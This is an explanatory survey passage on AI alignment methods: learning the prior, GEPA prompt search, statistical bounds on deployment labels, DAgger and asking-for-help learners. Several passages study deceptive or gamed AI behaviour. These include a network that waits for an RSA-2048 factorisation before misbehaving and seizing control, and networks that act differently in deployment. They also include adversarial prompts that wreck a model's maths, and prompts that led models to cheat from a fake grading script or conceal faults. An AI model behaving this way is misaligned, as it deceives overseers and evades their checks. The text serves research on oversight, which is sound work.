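Helpers can find the passage about huskies, but the scheme also requires judging how plausible z is as a whole. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, examined this problem in *Learning the smooth prior*, a set of notes from January 2021. If z is a collection of statements, the simplest reading of Prior(z) is the probability that all of them are true. For a thousand independent statements, each 99 per cent likely, that probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If any statement is certainly false, the probability is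 zero.

Real statements are not independent, so this multiplication gives the wrong answer. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and "a husky is a big, fluffy dog that's very similar to a wolf" are almost the same claim, so counting both should hardly lower the total. Irving was concerned that a language model could produce a huge number of these near-duplicates. It could change the husky sentence slightly at each step until it became a sentence about ripe tomatoes being red. Neighbouring sentences would mean nearly the same thing and the first and last would be unrelated, but there would be no obvious place to divide the series into separate claims. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites an earlier experiment in which Bowman and colleagues produced similar, though less tidy, series with a real language model.

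People can only consider a few statements together, so Irving asked whether their judgements about small groups could determine the probability of the whole. In general they can't, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with a four-sided die. For the statements "the roll is 1 or 2", "the roll is 1 or 3" and "the roll is 1 or 4", each pair is true together with probability 1/4, and so are all three. Replacing the last statement with "the roll is 2 or 3" leaves each pair's probability at 1/4, but all three can no longer be true together. A person who looked only at pairs could not tell the two sets apart, and a dishonest helper could use the pairs to make an impossible z look reasonable.

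Asking people only about the changes from one version of z to the next would not remove this problem, because the plausibility of a changed sentence may depend on many other passages. People could still miss a contradiction like the one in the die example. Irving and his colleague Rohin Shah thought researchers would need to understand when judgements about small groups go wrong, so that they could add a suitable safety margin or rule out arguments that exploit the failures.

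Irving thought z would likely end up being the weights themselves. Finding z would then take almost no extra work, because the developer would train the network in the usual way, and all the difficulty would be in understanding the network. Barnes had already compared her version of the scheme to Microscope AI, an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. In Microscope AI, developers train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge to help people do the task without running the network on it. Imitative generalisation would search directly for something people can understand, whereas Microscope AI extracts it from a network after training, but this difference mostly disappears if z is the weights.

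Some evidence suggests that people can learn from networks in this way. OpenAI's Microscope was a collection of images showing what each important neuron and layer in several vision networks responds to, and Barnes reported that the team behind it learned a lot about dog breeds by looking through it. But this may be an easy case, because people are very good at understanding pictures of dogs. Learning a lot from a network also falls far short of learning everything that makes it accurate.

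In a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving saw two ways to keep such a system safe. People's approximate judgements might be accurate enough to fall within the safety margins. Otherwise, developers would need a reliable way to extract what a network has learned, and would then let it act only on the parts that people can interpret. That restriction could make the system less capable than a rival's, because it would stop the network from using some of the information that helps it predict.

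### Experiments on searching over text

Researchers have made more progress with short texts. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method of the same name that rewrites a language model's instructions to raise its reward. It starts with a simple prompt and tries it on a small batch of tasks. A language model then reads a record of the attempts, including the reasoning, scores and any error messages, and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same batch, GEPA keeps it and scores it on a separate validation set.

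GEPA picks the next prompt to rewrite at random from those that do best on at least one validation task, favouring prompts that lead on more tasks. On four tasks, this raised scores by an average of 12.44 points over the starting prompt, against 6.05 points when the search always rewrote the prompt with the best average. Always rewriting that prompt tended to leave the search stuck on one approach, which would presumably also be a danger in a search for z.

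Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. Both started from Qwen3 8B, a small open model. GRPO had 24,000 trials (scored attempts) for each task. The scores below are percentages.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Trials GEPA used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
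| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (getting outside help without revealing private details) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

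GEPA won on five of the six tasks with far fewer trials, and most of those were for validation. The biggest gain was on HotpotQA, where the system searches for documents, reads a summary of what it found and searches again. GEPA's prompt for the second search tells the model to look for what is still missing. If the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region. A prompt can state this lesson in one sentence, but a method that learns only from scores may need many attempts to pick it up.

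GRPO did better on AIME-2025, perhaps because skill at hard mathematics is difficult to write down as advice. But the test has only 30 problems, so the six-point gap is fewer than two problems. The GRPO runs may have been a weak baseline. On HotpotQA, GRPO gained one point in 24,000 trials, and Agrawal and colleagues cite other work that used hundreds of thousands. So the results support the claim that learning through text can be very efficient when there are few trials, but they don't show that it would still do better if both methods had as much training as they could use.

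Biddulph and Carroll compared prompts with reinforcement learning on three tasks. One rewarded a model for following misleading hints in multiple-choice questions, another for agreeing with the delusions of trusting users but not sceptical ones, and the third for concealing faults in its own word puzzles. The prompts did worse than reinforcement learning on two of the three. Biddulph and Carroll suggested that some strategies may be hard to express in language, and noted that GEPA makes a few large changes whereas reinforcement learning makes many small ones.

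A useful z has to make sense to someone other than the model used in the search, and Agrawal and colleagues found some encouraging evidence that this is possible. They gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, a weaker model from a different company. GPT-4.1 Mini's average score rose by 9.00 points, compared with 12.19 points with prompts written specifically for it. Most of the benefit therefore came from lessons that both models could use. We don't know whether people would also have benefited, because nobody in the experiment used the prompts to do the tasks.

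Another experiment by Agrawal and colleagues shows how differently a person and a model can respond to the same text. They used GEPA to search for prompts that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at mathematics without misstating the task. The prompt it found added trivia that a person would have ignored, including the facts that honey never spoils and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76 to 10 per cent, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer.

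Milder versions of this can occur without anyone looking for them. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* describes prompts that still caused some cheating after a language model had deleted the instructions to cheat. One still described the model being prompted as a "logic engine" interacting with a grading script, which made that model more likely to copy the answer from a fake script in the question. Similarly, in the cheaper version of learning the prior, where a language model replaces people in judging what z implies, the search might settle on a z that works well for the model for reasons that no labeller would see in the text.

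The bigger limitation is that these prompts can describe what a model learned in the last stage of training while leaving out nearly everything it learned before. Qwen3 8B had already learned language, arithmetic and a great deal about the world before GEPA started, so the prompt only had to record what would help it further. In an early version of the word-puzzle task, the model often left out criticism of its own work even before any optimisation, and *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* warns that a prompt need not mention a habit the model already has.

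GEPA also needed only 79 to 737 trials on training examples to reach its best results, while pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples. To replace pretraining, z would have to contain everything the model learned from those examples that the labellers didn't already know. For now, searching over text looks promising for passing on the lessons of a small, specialised D to labellers or models that already know a lot. If those labellers rely on a pretrained model for everything else, their labels will also depend on how that model generalises from its pretraining data.

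## What statistics says about labels from the deployment distribution

However good its labels are, the company still has to decide how many to collect on D\*, and whether more labels on D would work as well for less money. Statistical theory gives part of the answer when D\* is fixed. The company can use labels on D\* to test the network or to train it, and the two uses need different numbers of labels.

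### What a clean test proves

Suppose the network fails on a fraction p of D\*, and people check n of its answers at random. The chance that they find no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which drops to 5 per cent when np reaches 3. So after n checks with no failures, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. That bound is 0.3 per cent after a thousand checks and one in a million after about three million. At an hour each, three million checks would take one person about 1,700 years of full-time work.

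As before, people must check answers that the network did not train on. The company also can't keep trying new networks until one passes. If it tests 20 networks that each fail at a rate of 3/n, using a fresh sample each time, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

Clean checks on the archive don't by themselves give such a bound for D\*, but the company could derive one from the bound on D if it knew how different the two sets were. If no kind of question were more than ten times as common in D\* as in D, a failure rate below 0.3 per cent on D would mean a rate below 3 per cent on D\*. To establish that, though, the company would have to know which differences between questions affect the network.

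### Failures too rare to find by sampling

Kokotajlo pointed out a limit of this kind of guarantee in the comments under *Learning the prior*. Suppose a developer trains a network on N human answers and then uses it to answer 10N more questions from the same pool. The training and deployment questions are indistinguishable to the network, but it could still give a catastrophic answer to each question with probability 1/(10N). It would then answer all N training questions without a catastrophic failure about 90 per cent of the time, since e^(−0.1) is about 0.905. Over the next 10N questions, it would fail at least once with probability 1 − e^(−1), or about 63 per cent.

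This is consistent with the 3/n bound. N clean answers only rule out failure rates above 3/N, which is 30 times the rate of Kokotajlo's policy. Ruling out the policy itself with 95 per cent confidence would take 30N checks, but there are only 10N questions, so the company would save no labour compared with having people answer them all.

Christiano agreed that the scheme only bounds average quality, and said that developers need something else for failures too rare to appear in training. The main candidate is adversarial training, in which a second system searches for inputs that make the network fail, and the developer trains the network on those inputs. Christiano argued that this still requires learning the prior, because an adversary that finds a bad answer doesn't help if people cannot tell it from a good one.

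*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* follows Christiano in dividing the goal in a similar way. A developer can be satisfied with a model that earns high reward on average and always behaves acceptably. Establishing that it always behaves acceptably would take a very large number of labels on random inputs from D\*. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have tried to estimate very small failure probabilities by analysing a network's structure. Their first method did worse than importance sampling, an established technique that deliberately tests unusual inputs and corrects for their rarity.

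How much this matters depends on the damage a single failure can do. The company can tolerate one absurd inflation forecast in 50,000, but the same rate would be unacceptable for a system whose failures kill people. The objection also applies to a rival that fits a network directly to D, and that rival has no bound on average quality in D\* either, unless it runs checks there. So Kokotajlo's argument limits what deployment-labelled training can guarantee, but it doesn't favour the alternative.

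### Random training data or random checks

In a reply to Christiano's post, Hubinger argued that i.i.d. data was the wrong explanation for the scheme's benefits. Inductive bias still matters when training and deployment inputs come from the same source, and the two sets always differ at least in timing, because deployment inputs arrive after training. A deceptive network might detect this difference and prioritise results on the deployment inputs.

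Christiano's standard example of this uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A computer can multiply the primes instantly, but nobody could find them when he came up with the example. A network could behave well until its input contains the two factors, and badly from then on. It would pass every earlier test. Even an adversary who understood the network perfectly could not show it an input that triggers the bad behaviour without first factorising the number. One reader suggested letting the adversary edit the network, so that "misbehave if someone has factorised RSA-2048" becomes "misbehave". Another replied that the network could implement the condition in such a tangled form that finding it would take far too much computation.

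Hubinger thought the real benefit of the scheme was that people with access to z can check any answer the network gives. If they choose which answers to check at random, the checked answers are a representative sample of the network's behaviour in use. A deceptive network would then have less freedom than if its developers trusted it because the data looked i.i.d.

Shah asked how checking deployed answers at random differed from testing on a validation set of held-back labels. Random checks split the deployment inputs into a validation sample and a remainder, so the usual guarantee for i.i.d. data applies. He also doubted that random checks would solve the RSA-2048 problem. Suppose a network is trained to imitate people's forecasts of new COVID cases over the next 14 days, given the cases on each of the last 14 days and a formula under which cases grow by about 10 per cent a day. The network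 could give the formula's answer until someone factorises RSA-2048, then predict a billion cases and take over the world while everyone stays at home.

Hubinger replied that reviewers could ask the network to justify its answers and reject any justification that depended on the date. He also doubted that it would be hard to make the choice of checks truly unpredictable. By the end, the two mostly agreed that training on the validation distribution helps capability, because it makes the network likely to do well in validation, and that drawing the validation data from the deployment distribution helps safety, because it makes the validation result a reliable guide to how the network will behave in deployment. Hubinger still wanted a separate term, partly because he hoped that people could check an answer without producing their own, while Shah preferred the existing vocabulary.

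Shah's reduction seems right. A developer who trains only on D can get the same guarantee of average quality by using n labels to check the network on D\*, and needs labels on D\* for training only if the network fails those checks. Both methods therefore need labels on D\* to get the guarantee, and a fair comparison would count them for both.

When D\* is fixed, the company can also make the checks hard to cheat by running the network on all of D\* before picking at random which answers to check. The network cannot have treated the checked answers differently, whatever it knows about the date, so the bound covers the whole batch. The drawback is that nobody can use the answers until the checks are finished. If inputs keep arriving and the company uses the answers immediately, a network can change its behaviour after many clean checks. With random checks on 1 per cent of answers, a network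 that started giving bad answers would give an average of 99 before reviewers saw one.

Checking may also take less work than labelling. It need not take more, since reviewers can always work out their own answer and compare it with the network's. Often checking is easier. A factorisation, for example, is very hard to find but easy to confirm by multiplying. If a careful forecast takes an hour and reviewing one with its reasons takes ten minutes, 3,000 checks take 500 hours instead of 3,000. Hubinger suggested training the network through debate and then running full debates on randomly chosen questions during deployment.

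Shah worried that such a check assumes that whatever convinces a person is true. Reviewers who miss half of all failures at random only weaken the bound from 3/n to 6/n. But if they always miss a certain kind of failure, no number of clean checks can bound how often it occurs. A network trained to be convincing may well produce failures of this kind.

### How many old labels a new one is worth

When the company uses labels for training, labels on D can sometimes stand in for labels on D\*. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, worked out the best accuracy that any method can guarantee with a given number of each. They study a learner that sorts inputs into two classes by choosing a rule h from a fixed set. Let E(h) be the rule's excess error on D, meaning how much more often it is wrong than the best rule in the set, and let E\*(h) be its excess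 error on D\*. A number ρ is a transfer exponent from D to D\* if there is some constant C such that, for every rule h,

C · E(h) ≥ E\*(h)^ρ.

The smallest such ρ gives the tightest limit on how badly a rule can do on D\* if it does well on D. If C is 1 and a rule has an excess error of 1 per cent on D, its excess error on D\* is at most 1 per cent when ρ is 1, 10 per cent when ρ is 2, and about 22 per cent when ρ is 3.

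Suppose the company has n labels on D and m on D\*. If the labels may be very noisy, the best excess error that any method can guarantee on D\* is, apart from constant and logarithmic factors,

min{ (d/n)^(1/(2ρ)), (d/m)^(1/2) },

where d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the set of rules is. The first term is the accuracy the company can get from D alone, and the second is the accuracy it can get from D\* alone. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two, the company loses little by ignoring whichever dataset is less informative. Hanneke and Kpotufe found this surprising, since one would expect a good method to gain from both.

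If the labels on both sets are equally noisy and we ignore d, n labels on D are about as useful as n^(1/ρ) labels on D\*. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020) calls n^(1/ρ) the effective data size that one dataset contributes to the other.

| Labels on D | Worth on D\* if ρ = 1 | If ρ = 2 | If ρ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 million | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 1 billion | about 32,000 | 1,000 |

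The table leaves out d and the constants, which can be large, so the ratios are more reliable than the individual figures. To make D worth ten times as much, the company needs 10^ρ times as many labels on it, or a thousand times as many if ρ is 3.

So labels that are quicker to obtain can save time at first but take more time overall as the accuracy target rises. Suppose ρ is 2, a label on D takes one second to obtain, and a label on D\* takes an hour. Matching 1,000 labels on D\* takes a million labels on D, or 278 hours of work instead of 1,000. Matching 10,000 takes 100 million labels on D, or about 28,000 hours instead of 10,000. On these figures, the two methods take the same time at 3,600 labels on D\*, and the case for labels on D\* gets stronger as the company wants more accuracy.

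The exponent is high when D has few examples of the cases that most affect performance on D\*. In one of Hanneke and Kpotufe's examples, the right rule is a threshold on a line. Inputs in D\* are spread evenly around the threshold, while those in D thin out close to it on one side. A slightly misplaced threshold then causes many errors in D\* but hardly any in D, so it takes many labels from D to notice the mistake. Transfer in the other direction is easy, with an exponent of 1, because a threshold learned from D\* would also do well on D. This suggests that a developer buying labels in advance should concentrate on hard, borderline cases.

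The exponent can be below 1, in which case labels on D are worth more than labels on D\*. This can happen if D has more examples near the threshold, or if its labels come from a controlled laboratory while those on D\* come from a noisy real-world setting. The forecasting company may be in a similar position, since its archive contains real outcomes and its labels on D\* are opinions. The theory assumes both sets of labels are correct apart from random noise, so it doesn't cover a bias that the forecasters share.

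Sometimes no finite exponent exists. In the dog photograph example, the snow rule has no excess error on D but a lot on D\*, so no choice of C and ρ satisfies the inequality for it. In such cases, which worry safety researchers most, no number of labels on D can replace labels on D\*.

A developer usually won't know ρ, but Hanneke and Kpotufe show that it can still keep the total cost close to the lowest possible, provided the same rule is best on both D and D\*. The developer spends equal amounts on labels from D and D\*, doubling the budget each round, and collects a large number of unlabelled inputs from D\*, which are cheap. It stops when the labels on D\* are enough by themselves, or when all the rules that fit D well agree on nearly all of the unlabelled inputs. In the dog example, the snow and wolf rules would disagree about every husky on grass, so the developer would keep buying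 labels on D\*. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe their procedures as theoretical, and nobody can search all the functions that a large neural network could represent to check whether those that fit D well agree. For language models, researchers have had to measure transfer by experiment.

### When a few new labels are enough

The finding that one dataset may as well be ignored does not hold in general. *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024) distinguishes two regimes. In the weak regime, the earlier result holds, and the company can do no better than to use the more informative dataset alone. In the strong regime, a few labels on D\* eliminate the rules that only work on D, and the many labels on D then pick out a very accurate rule from those that remain.

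One of their examples can be restated as a forecasting problem. Suppose wages and energy prices always moved together in the archive, and inflation depended only on wages. The learner must predict inflation as either c times wages or c times energy prices, and the correct rule is wages with c = 1. On D, both rules have the same error for any given c. On D\*, where wages and energy prices move independently, the wage rule has an excess mean squared error of (1 − c)², while the energy-price rule has one of 1 + c², which is never below 1.

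With a million labels on D, the company could estimate c very precisely but could not tell which cause to use. With a hundred labels on D\*, it could tell that the cause was wages, but if it used only those labels, its excess error would be around one in a hundred. With both sets, it could get the excess error close to one in a million, ignoring constants. The small sample from D\* makes the whole archive useful, so hiring forecasters for a hundred hours would be well worth the money.

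That changes if the learner can mix the two causes. Any weighted average of wages and energy prices fits the archive perfectly, so only the labels on D\* can determine the weights, and a bigger archive would not help. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that the weak regime applies whenever the set of rules includes every weighted average of its members and the error measure is convex, as squared error is. This covers ordinary linear regression. The functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent generally don't form such a set, so the theorem doesn't settle which regime applies to networks. But a network can rely partly on snow and partly on ears, and then a few huskies on grass might reduce its reliance on snow without removing it.

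The way a developer combines the labels matters too. Hanneke and Kpotufe analyse several common methods and find that each can waste information or do harm. If a developer pools all the labels, those from D can outweigh those from D\*. Suppose a new law reverses the answer to some question. A learner trained on 10,000 old labels and 4,000 new ones will give the old answer every time, although the new labels alone would have been enough to get it right. If the developer trains one network on each dataset and uses further labels on D\* to choose between them, they may pick the worse network by chance when those further labels are few.

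They also examine an idealised form of fine-tuning, in which the developer uses D to narrow down the rules and then picks the remaining rule that does best on D\*. This works well in the weak regime if the same rule is best on both sets. If training on D has already eliminated every rule that works on D\*, further labels cannot restore one. Hanneke and Kpotufe's own method first uses the labels on D\* to eliminate rules, then uses D to choose among those that remain, as far as the data allow. It needs no prior knowledge of how D and D\* are related, and apart from constant factors it never does worse than training on D\* alone.

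## What theory says about retraining during use and asking for help

The bounds so far treat D\* as a fixed pool of questions. When inputs keep arriving and the developer keeps retraining, the delay before each update matters too. In some tasks, the system's mistakes also determine which inputs it receives next. Theorists have studied both problems and worked out how rarely a system can ask for help and still stay safe.

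### Low stakes and slow retraining

Christiano proposed studying cases where no small number of decisions matters much. In this low-stakes setting, a system receives inputs x[1], x[2] and so on up to x[T], and gives an output for each. The stakes, ρ, are the largest difference that a single output can make to the total value of what happens, supposing the system behaves well on every later input. The latency, k, is a number of decisions here. The goal is to do nearly as well as an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers want. Christiano asks for a total value within

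O(ρk√T)

of the aligned model's, where the O means that the formula ignores constant factors.

The total at stake over T decisions is about ρT, so the permitted loss is a share k/√T of the total. If ρ is 1 and the system makes 100 million decisions, a latency k of 1,000 decisions gives a permitted loss of 10 million, or a tenth of the total. With a latency of 100,000, the permitted loss is a billion, ten times the total, so even a system that did as badly as possible would meet the goal.

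With the forecasting company's latency of a week, or 7,000 answers, the permitted loss would fall below the total at stake only after 49 million questions, which would take 134 years. But delay need not be this harmful. Suppose the company ran 7,000 copies of the learner in rotation, so that each got its last label back before its next turn. Each copy would make T/k decisions and lose about ρ√(T/k), so together they would lose about ρ√(kT). The share of the total lost would be √(k/T), which falls to a tenth after 100 weeks. Nobody would train 7,000 separate networks, but the calculation suggests that the number of times a developer can retrain matters more than the number of answers between retrainings.

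The √T comes from theorems about stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train a network, which adjusts the network's settings slightly after each small batch of examples. The theorems assume that the loss is convex, meaning that averaging two groups of settings never gives a higher loss than the average of their two losses. Training then can't get stuck in a poor solution. Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption, but Christiano expected them to adapt at a similar rate anyway, and said the experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with that. He also conceded that nobody can measure the value of each output exactly, since the consequences may take years to appear. Developers would have to settle for doing as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what people know at the time.

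The setting assumes there are no sudden disasters, including the rare failures that a fixed sample would miss. It requires that AI systems be unable to seize control or corrupt their own training faster than developers can retrain them. Shah liked that this is an assumption about the environment and not about the AI system, because that makes it hard to exploit unfairly in a proposed solution. Low-stakes settings can still be dangerous, though. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps, where AI systems could do enormous damage if people didn't understand the steps.

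One commenter objected that the low-stakes setting leaves more of the original problem unsolved than it seems to. The network can adapt gradually to each new kind of input, but the training signal has to be correct on those inputs, so producing it requires all the generalising that the network no longer has to do. When a central bank tries something unprecedented, the company's forecasters have to label questions about it well using only what they know from the past. The bound assumes good labels, which learning the prior is meant to provide.

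### When mistakes lead to unfamiliar inputs

The company's forecasts hardly affect the next day's questions, but a self-driving car's steering determines its next camera images. Imitation learning trains a system to copy an expert at tasks like this. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, records the expert doing the task and trains a network to predict the expert's action in each situation. This method relies on generalisation if the network gets into situations that the expert avoided.

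Suppose a task has H steps, and the network would copy the expert wrongly in a fraction ε of the situations the expert encounters. The chance that it makes at least one mistake is up to about Hε. After a mistake, it may be in a situation the expert never encountered, and it may get every remaining step wrong. The expected number of mistakes can therefore grow in proportion to H²ε. If ε is 0.1 per cent and H is 100, the limit is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no effect on later inputs.

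To prevent this, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The developer trains a network on the expert's demonstrations, then lets the network do the task. For each situation the network reaches, the expert provides a label, which is the action they would have taken. The developer adds these labels to the dataset, retrains on all of it, and repeats. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert as answering whether they agree with the learner's action and, if not, what it should have done. DAgger is deployment-labelled training in which D\* consists of the situations the network's own actions lead to.

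The benefit depends on how easily the expert could recover from the network's mistakes. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the network errs in a fraction ε of the situations it reaches itself, it costs at most uHε more than the expert. With u at 2, the earlier figures give 0.2. But if a mistake puts the rest of the task beyond saving, u can be as large as H, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning. The guarantee for DAgger also requires a learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight, and that policy must do well on all the situations collected. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.)

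Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A person supplied the correct steering, and the learner was a simple linear controller. More demonstrations didn't help behaviour cloning, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and included no examples of recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. Each lap had about 1,000 steering decisions, made at five a second, so the expert had to label about 50 minutes of driving.

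A similar problem occurred in Super Mario Bros., where the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from further away, so its demonstrations didn't show how to get unstuck. DAgger fixed this too. DAgger helped much less with reading handwritten words one letter at a time, where a mistake's only effect is to give the learner a wrong previous letter. Cloning got 83.6 per cent of letters right and DAgger got 85.5.

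### How far fixed demonstrations can go

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning can do much better than the H² bound suggests. They analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which developers already use to train language models. The loss adds up −log p over the steps of a demonstration, where p is the probability the network gives the expert's action. The sum measures the probability the network gives the whole demonstration, so training on it fits whole demonstrations and not just separate steps.

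Foster and colleagues directly bound the chance q that the network and the expert would disagree anywhere in an attempt at the task. The two take the same path until they first disagree, so q is the same whether we follow the expert's path or the network's, and later errors in unfamiliar situations cannot increase it. The network therefore loses at most q times the total reward available. The older analysis instead bounded the error rate at a single step and multiplied it by H, the number of steps.

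The table compares the guarantees when each step is worth up to one point. Here n is the number of demonstrations, or of attempts the expert labels, and C is the logarithm of the number of policies the network could represent. The formulas leave out constants and minor terms, and the last column uses H = 100, n = 1,000 and C = 10.

| Method | Points lost, at most | Example, out of 100 points |
|---|---|---|
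| Cloning, older analysis | H²C/n | 100 |
| Cloning with logarithmic loss | HC/n | 1 |
| DAgger | uHC/n | 1 if u = 1, 10 if u = 10 |
| Cloning an expert who acts partly at random | H√(C/n) | 10 |

The second row depends on three conditions. The network must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly (realisability). The expert must always take the same action in the same situation. And the network must use the same settings at every step, as language models do, because otherwise C grows with H. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can improve on HC/n for every set of policies that meets these conditions, even if it can question the expert during training and the expert can easily recover from mistakes. If the settings differ between steps, labelling the situations the learner itself reaches can still help.

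Realisability probably fails in both games that Ross and colleagues used. The kart's controller was a weighted sum of colour values from a 25-by-19-pixel image, and a person's steering is unlikely to fit that formula. The Mario expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, which the learner could not see. Company forecasters with years of experience that the network lacks could create the same problem. Foster and colleagues leave open how much expert labels during training would help in such cases.

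In the paper's experiments, the trained network had the same design as the expert network, so realisability held. On a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the share of the reward lost did not increase significantly as the tasks got longer. On a third task, closing a string of brackets in the right order, the network did worse with longer strings, apparently because the expert's policy became more complex.

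The theorem weakens one argument for using labels from deployment, which is that small errors must compound in long tasks. It doesn't cover a shift between D and D\*, because it assumes the expert's demonstrations come from the environment where the network will work. For example, if every demonstration took place on snow, a network trained by cloning could still learn a rule that fails on grass.

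### Asking only when unsure

DAgger needs an expert to label every situation in the learner's practice runs, and it assumes that those runs can start again after a failure. In its kart-racing experiment, the game put the kart back on the track whenever it fell off. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents a learner for environments that never reset, and gives the example of a sales representative who can't restart the relationship with a client after offending them. This learner does the real task from the beginning, and hands a decision to a human demonstrator when it is unsure what the demonstrator would do.

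The learner has a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, which may be infinite, and a prior probability for each. When the demonstrator acts, the learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then considers every candidate whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that candidate and all the likelier ones. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these candidates gives it, and asks the demonstrator the rest of the time. Suppose one candidate gives 70 per cent to recommending restaurant A and 30 to restaurant B, and another gives 50 to each. The learner recommends A 50 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent of the time, and asks the demonstrator the remaining 20 per cent.

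Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

S = A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where A is the number of possible actions and w is the prior probability of the true model of the demonstrator. It follows that the expected number of questions in the first t steps is at most S^(1/3) · t^(2/3), so the rate of asking goes to zero. The chance that the learner ever stops considering the true model is at most α/w. A smaller α therefore makes the learner safer but allows it to ask far more questions.

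Cohen and colleagues tested the learner on an invented travel agency with three fussy clients, using 531,441 candidate models and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, about 12,000 of which brought a request, the learner asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client quit. If every candidate starts out equally likely, S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, and the theorem's bound allows a question at every step until t exceeds that number. The learner did well, but the bound put no practical limit on its questions in this test. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether they can improve the dependence on α.

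Cohen and colleagues also prove that if a disaster would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, it stays unlikely with the learner in charge, provided the true model remains under consideration. The bound tightens slowly, since making the disaster a million times less likely under the demonstrator adds only about 14 to the main logarithm in the formula. The proof also requires the environment to respond the same way whether the demonstrator or the learner chose the action. The main weaknesses that Cohen and colleagues acknowledge are that the true model must be on the list and that developers must choose α well without knowing w.

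Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider a learner that can ask a mentor what to do and otherwise gets no feedback. The overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of the chances of avoiding it at each decision. They assume that advice transfers between similar inputs. If the learner takes the action that the mentor would take for a different input, the added risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs.

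That assumption is not enough by itself. In the worst case, a learner whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that advice about one is useless in the others. Suppose there are a million sections, L is 1, and the learner makes 100 million decisions but asks only 100,000 questions. It never asks about at least nine-tenths of the sections, and its guesses there are wrong half the time. Each wrong guess adds a risk of at most one in two million, but together they leave about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

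Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by limiting how complicated the mentor's policy can be. The learner must know a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and the set must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which measures how hard the set is to learn from a stream of inputs. A finite VC dimension is enough if the environment cannot concentrate its inputs too heavily in a small region. The learner keeps a weight for each policy and updates the weights by asking the mentor at random times, which limits how many mistakes it makes. It also asks when an input is too far from every earlier input where the mentor took the action the learner now proposes, which limits the harm from each mistake.

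If n numbers describe each input, the share of T decisions where the learner asks for help falls like T^(−1/(4n+2)), and its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor falls like T^(−1/(2n+1)). The table gives both factors for 100 million decisions. It leaves out constants and logarithms, which could make the true bounds much larger.

| Numbers describing each input | Share of decisions where it asks | Extra risk of catastrophe |
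|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 65% | 42% |
| 100 | 96% | 91% |

With ten numbers, halving the share of questions would take about four trillion times as many decisions. Neural networks typically describe an input with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so these bounds don't show that asking for help would be practical. They are worst-case bounds, and a real task may be much easier, as the travel agency task was.

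The learner also has to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Plaut and colleagues suggest that existing detectors could do this, but some of them did poorly in the CoinRun tests.

Plaut and colleagues ended by asking whether a learner could avoid catastrophe and also earn high rewards when its actions have permanent effects and it gets only one attempt. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that does this under standard assumptions from online learning. The number of questions it asks and the total reward it misses both grow more slowly than the number of decisions, so it can do the job well while needing help less and less often.

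### Whether neural networks can have such guarantees

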